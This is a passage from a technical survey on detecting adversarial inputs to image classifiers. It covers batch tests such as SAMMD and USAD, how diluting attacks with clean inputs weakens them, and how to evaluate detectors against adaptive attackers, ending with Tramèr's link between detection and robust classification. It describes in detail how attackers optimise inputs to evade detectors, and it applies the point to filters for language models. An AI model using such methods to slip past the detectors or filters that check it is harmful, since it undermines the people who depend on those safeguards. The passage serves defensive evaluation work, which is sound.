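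The third problem is that a permutation test assumes independent inputs, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph. When Gao and colleagues tested for differences within such dependent data, where there were none to find, the test rejected more than 5% of the time. SAMMD instead uses a wild bootstrap, which preserves the dependence by multiplying the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are similar for neighbouring inputs. Clean inputs can also be dependent, as consecutive video frames are, so a permutation test could cause false alarms on ordinary traffic too.

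In batches of 500 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of the valid tests in the comparison for each of the six attacks. It also worked when the internal representation came from a different network than the one under attack. Two alternatives, one based on the Mahalanobis distance, were unusable because they rejected far more than 5% of clean batches.

Gao and colleagues also modified PGD to lower the test statistic as well as fool the classifier. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected them. The attack targeted a version of SAMMD with a fixed kernel, because SAMMD normally fits its kernel only after the batch arrives. Fitting the kernel this late may not protect SAMMD for long, because the kernel has only three adjustable numbers, and an attacker with similar clean images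 could fit them to his own batch in advance.

### USAD: comparing spread and response to noise

SAMMD needs fairly large batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that SAMMD's power against PGD with a budget of 4/255 was 0.83 for 50 images and 0.29 for 10. They argue that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average position of the data, while attacks also change how widely the images spread and how they respond to noise. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), combines one statistic for each of these effects.

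Variance discrepancy (VD) compares spread. With a Gaussian kernel ℓ on the internal representation f, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread of a distribution is

V = 1 − E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))]

VD is the square of the difference between V for the clean sample and V for the batch. In the earlier example, both groups have a spread of 0.551, so VD is zero even though MMD² is 0.896. If the batch were instead −2, 1 and 4, centred on the clean values but more spread out, VD would be 0.195 and the estimate of MMD² would be −0.10. With enough data, MMD would also detect this difference, but VD measures it directly.

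Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how noise changes the internal representations of images in the clean sample and the batch. For each image, it makes 200 copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/255 and computes the covariance matrix of the copies' representations. This matrix records how far and in which directions the noise moves the representations. PCD is the squared MMD between the clean and batch collections of matrices, using a kernel that measures similarity between matrices.

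Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to be less stable than clean ones because they lie near the decision boundary. However, the results on softmax confidence showed that strong attacks can have the opposite effect. This matters less for PCD than for a one-sided score, because PCD increases when the batch responds either unusually strongly or weakly. VD also increases when a batch is too spread out or too concentrated.

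To combine VD and PCD, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly draw pairs of clean samples, compute both statistics on each pair, and estimate their covariance matrix Σ. The combined statistic is tᵀΣ⁻¹t, where t = (VD, PCD). This puts the two on a common scale and gives less weight to information they share. They then set the threshold with a permutation test, holding Σ fixed.

The experiments compared USAD with SAMMD and with tests that combine several kernels, of which MMD-DUAL was the strongest on small batches. The table shows power at the 5% significance level against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the last three rows, the attacker knows the classifier and the detector, and uses PGD to raise the classification loss while lowering the detection statistic.

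| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD, adaptive attack | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| VD, adaptive attack | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
| USAD, adaptive attack | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

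VD alone is enough to detect the ordinary attack, but its power on 10 images falls to 0.186 against the adaptive attack, while USAD still reaches 0.818. Apparently, an attacker can restore the normal spread fairly easily but has a harder time restoring the response to noise as well.

These results do not rule out a better attack. Zhou and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for only five steps, which is few for an attack with two goals. As written, the objective also subtracts the detection statistic from the total loss with no tunable weight.

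Power also depends on the attack and the setup. At a budget of 1/255, USAD's power on batches of 50 ranged from 0.22 against BIM to 0.81 against FGSM. Against PGD at 3/255, PCD's power was 0.924 in the main experiment but only 0.313 in a later comparison on the same type of network, even though the later comparison used 100 reference images instead of 50, which should have increased power.

VD took 0.016 seconds per batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images, while USAD took 0.132 seconds, mostly because of the noisy copies. Both methods need the classifier's internal representation, so someone who sees only labels or probabilities cannot run them.

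### Dilution by clean inputs

Most of these experiments used batches containing only adversarial images. If only a share η of the batch is adversarial, its distribution is (1 − η)P + ηA, where P is the distribution of clean inputs and A is the distribution of adversarial inputs. The clean part contributes nothing to the difference from P, so MMD shrinks to η times its value for a fully adversarial batch, and MMD² shrinks to η² times its value. When 10% of the batch is adversarial, MMD² is a hundredth of what it would be for a fully adversarial batch, while the random variation between samples hardly changes.

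Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into batches of 50, again using PGD with a budget of 4/255, and measured how often each test rejected:

| Share of clean images | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.344 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 0.274 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 80% | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

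When ten of the 50 images in a batch are adversarial, SAMMD and MMD-DUAL reject the batch hardly more often than they reject a clean one. VD does better than USAD in this setting because PCD, whose own power here is 0.066, adds mostly noise to USAD.

Larger batches improve detection up to a point. For VD and PCD, Zhou and colleagues show that halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), if the attack's effect on the statistic stays about the same. With 100 reference images, raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 increases the effective size only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100. In their experiment with a budget of 8/255 and 10% adversarial images, this increase in batch size raised USAD's power from 0.650 to 0.961. When only 1% or 2% of the images were adversarial, every test had little power. A defender who expects rare attacks therefore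 needs a larger reference sample as well as larger batches.

An attacker can dilute a batch without any optimisation by sending ordinary images between the adversarial ones. Testing each customer's inputs separately doesn't stop this, but it prevents other customers' clean traffic from hiding the attack.

### When a batch test is the right tool

A batch test suits decisions about a whole collection. Gao and colleagues give the example of a company that acquires a dataset and wants to check that it contains only natural data before training on it. Zhou and colleagues propose monitoring a stream of queries. After an alarm, the operator could slow down the source, call in a human or run a more compute-intensive detector on each input. VD and PCD can also be split into contributions from individual images to rank the images for inspection, but the error guarantee does not cover that ranking.

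The test is poorly suited to isolated attacks that need an immediate response. If 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, almost every batch of 50 is clean. Testing 10,000 clean inputs in separate batches of 50 at the 5% significance level produces ten false alarms on average.

Defenders can also use the rejection count they monitor for a single-input detector as a simple batch test, so a detector too weak to rely on for single inputs can still be useful for batches. At an FPR of 5%, a clean batch of 50 independent inputs has six or more rejections only 3.8% of the time. If ten of the inputs are adversarial and the detector catches half of all adversarial inputs, the batch reaches six rejections 76% of the time.

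### Natural shifts

Rejecting a batch means that its distribution differs from that of the reference sample, and an attack is only one possible reason. Grosse and colleagues found that harmless changes to MNIST digits can also produce large differences. The estimated MMD between unmodified training and test digits was 0.105. FGSM raised it to 0.281 with a perturbation of 0.07 and to 0.603 with a perturbation of 0.275, while mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306 and blurring them raised it to 1.021. An out-of-focus camera could therefore produce a larger MMD than an attack.

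The mix of classes also affects the result. If the reference sample is half cats and a batch is nearly all dogs, a sensitive test should reject the batch even if every picture is genuine. Comparing inputs only with reference images that get the same predicted label reduces this problem, but leaves fewer images for each test.

VD and PCD respond to fewer kinds of change than a general test does, which helps if a natural shift changes neither spread nor response to noise. Zhou and colleagues report that in one experiment the two statistics clearly separated attacked batches from harmlessly shifted ones. But they warn that a harmless shift can trigger the test if it changes either quantity, and that the reference sample must represent the inputs seen in use.

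## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows the detector needs only one image within the perturbation limit that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Ordinary attacks reveal little about whether such an image exists, because they are designed only to cause a wrong label.

Suppose a photograph has 1,000 misclassified variants within the budget, and the detector rejects 990 of them. An attack that ignores the detector and picks a variant at random is caught 99% of the time. An attacker who knows the detector can compare the suspicion scores of all 1,000 and submit one of the 10 that the detector accepts, which reduces the measured detection rate to zero.

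A real photograph has far too many variants to compare one by one, so the test uses gradients to pursue both goals at once:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · s(x + δ)

Here L is the classification loss, s is the suspicion score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary attack. If λ is too small, the attack fools the classifier but the detector rejects the image. If λ is too large, the detector accepts the image but the classifier still labels it correctly.

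The same reasoning applies to static detectors for language models, which are fixed filters that score a prompt or a response. A test of such a detector has to include inputs that someone has optimised against the model and the filter together.

### The share that is both accepted and misclassified

Evaluations often report attack success (the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong) and the detection rate as separate numbers. These two numbers do not determine how many attacks get through. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 100 attacked images wrong and the detector rejects 50 of the 100. The number of misclassified images that get through can be anywhere from 0, if the detector rejects exactly those images, to 50, if it rejects only the others.

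If a share *a* of the attacked images is misclassified and the detector rejects a share *r*, the share that is both misclassified and accepted is between *a* − *r* and *a*. An evaluator can count the exact share, since the test records the label and score for every image. This share measures the part of robust risk with detection that comes from attacks, but only as a lower bound, because a better search might find images that this one missed.

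AUROC is even less informative here because it does not measure performance at any particular threshold. It may also include attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, which the detector does not need to reject.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacks, three used principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most), two used other statistical tests, and two used randomisation or blurring. Six of the ten were much less effective than believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. Five added no robustness against attacks designed for them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

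One of the ten detectors was Grosse and colleagues' classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner had built for the unprotected network. When they attacked the protected network directly, they succeeded every time. Their attack has no fixed budget, so the measure of protection is how much the attack has to change an image. The average ℓ2 distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. A similar detector from Gong and colleagues, which used a separate network, caught 98% of the images built for the unprotected network and raised the distance to 2.31.

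Neither detector's authors had claimed that it worked on CIFAR-10. Catching 70% of even the ordinary attacks on that dataset required a false positive rate of 40%, and the adaptive attacks needed less than 5% more distortion than attacks on an unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner therefore warn against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone.

They also found that the most obvious objective for the attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Their search balances the size of the change against a penalty that applies until the attack succeeds. If the penalty varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no fixed balance works throughout, and the search fails to find adversarial images that exist. They therefore based the penalty on logits instead of probabilities and combined the classifier and detector into a single function that was close to linear.

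### The log-odds test and its strengthened version

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues checks how noise changes an image's logits. In their own evaluation against adaptive attacks, it still caught between 71% and 81% of them. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) re-examined the test in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, using a CIFAR-10 network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also trained a small neural network to detect attacks from the same information, the image's logits and the average logits of its noisy copies.

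The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 5% for one noise level. All three attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 99.9% | 100% |
| Makes the wrong label survive noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitates the logits of clean images | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Roth and colleagues had suggested the second attack as the way around their test. It makes the wrong label more stable, but the test measures how the logits move, and they can still move in a way the test flags while the label stays the same. The third attack targets this movement directly by searching for an image whose logits, with and without noise, resemble those of clean images from the wrong class. The second and third attackers have the same knowledge and budget, so the fall from 48.8% to 2.2% comes entirely from a better objective.

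Hosseini and colleagues then strengthened the detector by training it on images from the third attack. It caught 62.7% of new images from that attack at an FPR of 5%. When they attacked the strengthened detector directly, it caught only 1.7% of the images. This attack fooled the classifier every time, so the other 98.3% were accepted and misclassified.

Attacking the detector and retraining it on the results for 25 rounds did not help much. The final version caught 83.1% of images from the third attack, but only 2.9% from a new attack on that version. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, which is a broad claim to base on one network. A plausible reason is that the detector receives only 20 numbers, ten logits for the image and ten averages, and an attacker who can adjust 3,072 colour values has plenty of freedom to set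 those numbers.

### What an evaluator has to check

An adaptive attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is poor. Several checks help distinguish these cases.

The evaluator should measure the distance between each final image and its original, after clipping and rounding to valid pixel values. Errors of scale are easy to make. A change of 8/255 of the full pixel range is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1 that Hosseini and colleagues use. The evaluator also needs to convert budgets in different norms before comparing them. If an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a considerably larger overall change.

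Gradients can be useless even when the detector is weak. With rounding, the simplest example, a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. JPEG compression has the same problem because it includes a rounding step. The usual remedy is to compute the score with the real operation and the gradient with a smooth approximation. Kalita and Singh, for example, compute gradients as if JPEG compression left the image unchanged. Another check is to run a gradient-free attack. If it succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradients were misleading.

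Some detectors draw new random noise for each input. The gradient from a single draw depends partly on that noise, so the attack should average gradients over several draws, and the evaluator should score the final image with new draws. The attacker may also be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

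Testing with a single objective is not enough, as the log-odds test showed. An evaluator should try several objectives and a range of weights λ, run enough steps for the search to converge (unlike the five-step attack on USAD), and start from more than one point. Since a real attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image, an image should count as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds.

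The evaluator has to set the threshold on clean data and keep it fixed during the attack. The report should then give the false positive rate, attack success, the detection rate, and the share of images that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. Comparing the adaptive attack with the ordinary one needs no extra experiment. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so if the adaptive attack does worse, the evaluator has not found the best attack.

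### Decision Consistency as the attacker's weight rises

Kalita and Singh tested their consistency score against an attacker who knows it. The score combines label stability with changes in confidence when six mild operators alter the image. The attack raises the classification loss while penalising disagreement between the prediction for the attacked image and the predictions for its six altered copies. It ran for 20 steps on four CIFAR-10 networks. The attacker knew the operators but used different random noise from the defender.

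The first three columns below are their results at a budget of 8/255. They did not report how many images were both accepted and misclassified, so the last column gives the limits that their figures set on this number at an FPR of 5%.

| Weight on stability | Attack success | AUROC | Accepted and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 20% to 100% |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 15% to 86% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 4% to 9% |

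The limits follow from the definition of AUROC as the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The TPR never falls as the FPR rises, so if it is t at an FPR of 5%, the area is at least 0.95t. With an AUROC of 0.67, t is at most 0.67/0.95, or 71%. The attack fooled the classifier on 86% of the images, so even if every rejected image was misclassified, at least 15% of the images fooled the classifier and were not rejected. The upper limit is 86% because an AUROC of 0.67 is compatible with a TPR of zero at an FPR of 5%.

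Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can either fool the classifier or stay stable under the operators, but rarely both. The bottom row fits that description. It has the lowest AUROC in the table, 0.05, but also the least damaging attack, since 91% of the attempts did not change the prediction. The low AUROC therefore does not by itself mean that the detector failed completely.

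The middle row does not fit. At a weight of 1, the attack still fools the classifier on 86% of images, and the detector also accepts at least 15% of all images, probably many more. The AUROC of 0.67 apparently includes the 14% of images on which the attack failed, which may be unusually stable and lower the figure. Depending on how those images scored, the AUROC for the misclassified images alone is between 0.62 and 0.78. If clean and misclassified images had bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, the detector would catch roughly 11% to 29% of the misclassified images at an FPR of 5%. Between 61% and 77% of all attacked images would then be both misclassified and accepted.

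This calculation also allows a more favourable reading of the detector. If the AUROC for misclassified images is near 0.78, the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 comes entirely from failed attacks, and the attacker has not made successful images any harder to detect. But the detector was already weak at a weight of zero, where at least 20% of images got through.

Kalita and Singh point out that the score still separates wrong predictions from correct ones among the attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.79 in the middle row. But both groups in that comparison were attacked, and a detector in use has to distinguish misclassified images from clean ones.

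The attack's objective may partly explain the low success rate in the bottom row. At the start of the attack, the classifier still labels the image correctly, so the stability term rewards altered copies for keeping the correct label. With a weight of 5, this can hold the search at that label even if a stable wrong prediction exists within the budget. Kalita and Singh also tested no weights between 1 and 5, where an attacker might do better than at either. The pattern was similar at a budget of 4/255, with attack success falling from 98% to 70% to 6% and AUROC from 0.81 to 0.67 to 0.09. They acknowledge that a stronger or differently weighted attack might avoid the trade-off, and they do not claim adversarial robustness.

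### Recent detectors that claim to hold up

Three recent papers report adaptive tests of new detectors, each run by the researchers who built the detector. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the first two. The third detector, GeoDetect, works with models that process both images and text.

| Detector | Adaptive attack | Budget | FPR | Accepted and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency | PGD on loss and score | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5% | 77% to 79% |
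| Layer inconsistency | Orthogonal PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5% | 66% |
| Layer inconsistency | Orthogonal PGD | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 5% | 25% |
| Layer inconsistency with an adversarially trained classifier | PGD on loss and score | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5% | 6% to 7% |
| Signature-guided verifier | PGD on both networks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5.6% | 57% of successful attacks |
| Signature-guided verifier | Carlini and Wagner style | ℓ2, 3.0 | 5.6% | 96% of successful attacks |
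| GeoDetect | Iterative attack on loss and score | ℓ∞, 8/255 | not given | not given |

**Layer inconsistency.** The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* assumes that an attack's effect grows sharply at a few of the classifier's layers. The researchers compared images with harmlessly altered and attacked copies across 12 combinations of dataset and network. At least one layer amplified the difference beyond its normal range for 3.6% of the harmless changes and 87.5% of the attacks. Because this comparison requires the clean original, the detector instead uses small networks, trained on clean data, that try to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last intermediate layer. The detector treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. A second score measures how much learned image transformations change the prediction, relative to how much they change the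 internal representation.

Against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.95. When PGD targeted both the classifier and the combined score, 77% to 79% of the attacked images were misclassified and accepted by the detector at an FPR of 5%. Even a threshold that rejected half of all clean images let through 25% to 31% of the attacked images.

The attack might have been stronger with a larger weight on the suspicion score. The researchers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest gave the attacker the best average result at a false positive rate of 5%. A thorough test would keep raising the weight until the attack got worse.

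The researchers also tested whether the attacker's two goals conflict. For 1,000 adversarial images, they compared the direction that raises the classification loss with the direction that lowers the reconstruction score. The cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for opposite directions, had a median of −0.76 and was negative for 99.8% of the images. Yet more than three-quarters of the attacks achieved both goals. Even if the gradients conflict at one point, a search can still find another point that meets both goals. This is a further reason to doubt that the trade-off in Decision Consistency would hold against a better attack.

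Orthogonal PGD is designed to avoid this conflict by choosing steps towards one goal that do not undo progress on the other. Which detector did better under this attack depended on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, 66% of images got past the layer-inconsistency detector, compared with 86% for BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large external model. At the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better, missing 12% of images compared with 25% for the layer-inconsistency detector.

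To check for misleading gradients, the researchers ran a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries. Without a detector, it left only 5.5% of images correctly classified, but with the detector, only 2.4% of attacks got through. But the attack used the classifier's outputs and ignored the detector's score, so it tests whether the classifier's gradients were usable and barely tests the detector's.

Replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one reduced the share that got through to between 6% and 7%. The main results do not show how much of this improvement comes from the classifier alone. The large TRADES network from earlier keeps 63% of its correct predictions under AutoAttack, so for this result to hold, the combination would have to do far better than a typical robust classifier. With a weight of 1, raising the FPR from 5% to 20% changed the result by only 0.1 percentage points,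 so the stricter threshold caught almost nothing extra. The low share could mean that the two defences complement each other, or that the attack put too much weight on the score to change the label. Reporting attack success with and without the detector would help settle this, as would the plausibility check that Tramèr derives from the link between detection and robust classification.

**Signature-guided verification.** Vashagh and Razavi-Far train their verifier on attacks designed to fool it. For each class, they identify a signature, a pattern of up to 256 of the classifier's internal values that distinguish genuine images from attacked ones. They generate the training attacks by searching for images that the classifier gets wrong, that mislead the current verifier, and that match the signature of the wrong class. The verifier learns to assign these images their original label.

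Their evaluation passes several of the checks above. They confirmed that every adversarial image reached its intended class and stayed within the budget, and they report that attack success was at least 96.4% in every setting. Since nearly all attacks fooled the classifier, the 57% of successful attacks that bypassed the detector is close to the share of all attacked images that were both accepted and misclassified. (The bypass rate and the TPR of 39% do not add up to 100% because the bypass rate uses a separate threshold for each class, while the TPR is read at an FPR of exactly 5%.)

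Two ℓ∞ attacks not used in training had almost the same bypass rate as PGD. The ℓ2 attack raised the rate to 96% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but lowered it from 51% to 38% on STL-10. The attack budget may explain part of this difference. The training budget, a change of 8/255 to every value, has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, but 5.2 for STL-10 images at their full size of 96 by 96 pixels. The ℓ2 attack's budget of 3 is therefore larger than the training budget on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but smaller on STL-10.

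Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors, using each detector's own score to guide the attack. On CIFAR-10, between 98% and 100% of successful attacks bypassed softmax confidence, energy, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and a detector trained on internal activations. In a separate comparison, training the verifier without adaptive attacks raised its bypass rate from 54% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures lowered the bypass rate from 57% to 51%, so they made detection slightly worse, although they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

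Training against adaptive attacks helped here, whereas 25 rounds of it barely helped the detector of Hosseini and colleagues. This is probably because their detector could only reinterpret the logits of a fixed, vulnerable classifier, while the verifier is a full network that takes the image as input and can become more robust itself. The verifier therefore resembles an adversarially trained classifier, and it also loses accuracy on clean images, reaching 85.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks. When the system accepts an image, it still returns the classifier's more accurate label.

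*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a shared space. The detector measures how unusual an image's representation is compared with a batch of clean ones. One version uses the average distance to the nearest clean neighbours. Another estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, and trains a simple classifier on estimates from several layers.

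In matching images with captions, the neighbour distance had an AUROC of at least 0.995 against ordinary attacks on two versions of CLIP. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the score but optimised against a different clean batch from the one the detector used. The AUROC then fell to between 0.60 and 0.74 for CLIP. On one dataset, it was about 0.51 for two other models, close to guessing. The dimensionality score did better in most settings, with AUROCs up to 0.95. But against one attack on CLIP its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.32, so attacked images usually looked less suspicious than clean ones.

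Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the detector robust and say it still reliably distinguishes attacked from clean samples across all models. An AUROC of 0.51 or 0.32 contradicts this. The higher AUROCs are hard to interpret because they are reported without a detection rate at a fixed FPR or an attack success rate. A high AUROC could come from images on which the attack failed to change the model's answer.

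In eight of the 40 reported pairs of results, the detector's AUROC was higher under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one, in one case 0.90 compared with 0.74. Smaller reference batches in the adaptive test may explain some of the difference. But an attacker could have used the ordinary attack in those cases and done better, so the adaptive results overstate how well the detector would detect attacks. The adaptive attack also used a single weight of 0.1 on the detector's score, and trying a wider range of weights might have lowered the other AUROCs as well.

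## What can be proved about a detector

A proof can cover every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has tried, whereas a failed adaptive attack shows only that one search found nothing. Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector can build a robust classifier from it, which makes very strong detectors unlikely. Other researchers have built detectors with guarantees, but these detectors raise many false alarms.

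### Robust risk with detection

In Tramèr's notation, a detector f returns either a class or the symbol ⊥, for "reject". Take a clean input x with true label y. The detector fails on x if it mislabels x, if it rejects x, or if some input x̂ within distance ε of x gets a wrong label. The robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which it fails:

R(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

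Here d is the distance, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure because ⊥ is never the true label. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk.

Suppose a detector mislabels 5 of 100 clean pictures and rejects another 5. For 20 of the remaining 90, an attacker can find a variant that the detector accepts and mislabels. The risk counts all three groups, so it is 30%.

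### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's main theorem starts from a detector whose robust risk is β at a budget of ε. It constructs a classifier, with no reject option, whose robust risk is at most β at a budget of ε/2. On a received input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
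3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

To prove the theorem, suppose the detector does not fail on a clean input x, and the attacker moves x to some x̂ within ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted input, because the detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted input x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its label must also be y. The classifier therefore fails only where the detector fails. Its clean error is also no higher than the detector's, because the two give the same label on every clean input that the detector accepts.

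The proof would fail if the detector could reject x without penalty, because the search might then find no inputs or only inputs with a wrong label.

For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 6. The detector answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 5 to 7, and rejects everything else. An attacker who can move the cat by up to 4.8 can get it rejected but never labelled "dog". If the attacker moves it half as far, to 2.4, the classifier searches from 0 to 4.8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers "cat".

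Error-correcting codes work the same way. A sender can protect one bit by repeating it three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the digits, the receiver gets a mixed string and knows there was an error. Choosing the nearer valid string recovers the message only if noise flipped a single digit, so the code can detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's analogy, clean inputs correspond to the valid strings, and searching for a nearby accepted input corresponds to choosing the nearest valid string.

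### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction turns a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the received input x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if such an input exists and otherwise returns the classifier's label for x̂.

Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean input x, meaning that it gives the correct label y to every input within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker found an x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Since the detector accepts x̂, every input within ε/2 of x̂ must get that same wrong label. But the midpoint of x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it would need two different labels, which is impossible.

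Tramèr states this theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist. It does for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. But if the inputs are strings and the distance is the number of letters changed, two strings that differ in one letter have no midpoint.

In this direction, the detector performs poorly on clean data because it rejects every clean input whose label an attacker could change within ε/2. As a detector for a budget of 16/255, the large TRADES network would correctly accept only about 53% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which is its accuracy under attack at 8/255.

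### What "computationally inefficient" leaves open

The classifier built from a detector is impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector that works at 8/255, step 2 has to search about 10^2931 candidate images, since each of the 3,072 colour values has nine settings within 4/255. A gradient search would be faster but could miss the accepted inputs.

The construction needs no additional training data. If training data were the only constraint, robust detection and robust classification would be equally hard, apart from the factor of two in the perturbation budget. But if unlimited computation makes robust classification much easier, a practical detector might still succeed where every practical classifier fails.

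Tramèr doubts that classifiers lack robustness because they lack computation. In one artificial task, distinguishing points drawn from two Gaussian distributions, a robust classifier provably needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the failures occur on new images. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, when it presumably helps less.

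In some counterexamples, again artificial, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for those tasks. Tramèr regards them as unlike classifying natural images, which people recognise despite small perturbations.

Limits that hold for every classifier, fast or slow, do carry over to detectors. If some task forces any classifier with low clean error to have a robust risk of at least β at ε, any detector with equally low clean error has a robust risk of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

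### A plausibility check for published detectors

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with robust classifiers, whose literature is older and better tested. The reader converts the result reported for the detector at ε into robust accuracy with detection, then looks up the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure is much higher, either it implies a breakthrough in robust classification or the evaluation missed attacks that work.

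Robust risk with detection, which many papers do not report, is at most the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks the detector accepts, and the classifier's clean error. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5% and accepted 19% of adaptive attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, with an ℓ2 budget of 4. Its claimed robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.

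He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a better classifier than any known at the time. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
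| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Tramèr calls the implied robustness far beyond the state of the art in all 12 cases. That description fits most of them, but some gaps are only 2 or 4 percentage points, which is weak grounds for suspicion. The actual claims may still be stronger, because the implied accuracies are lower limits.

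The most common cause was that researchers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the result as evidence of robustness to all attacks. Some had run adaptive attacks that were too weak. Researchers claimed that one MNIST detector could withstand an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, but this is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace the image with one of a different digit.

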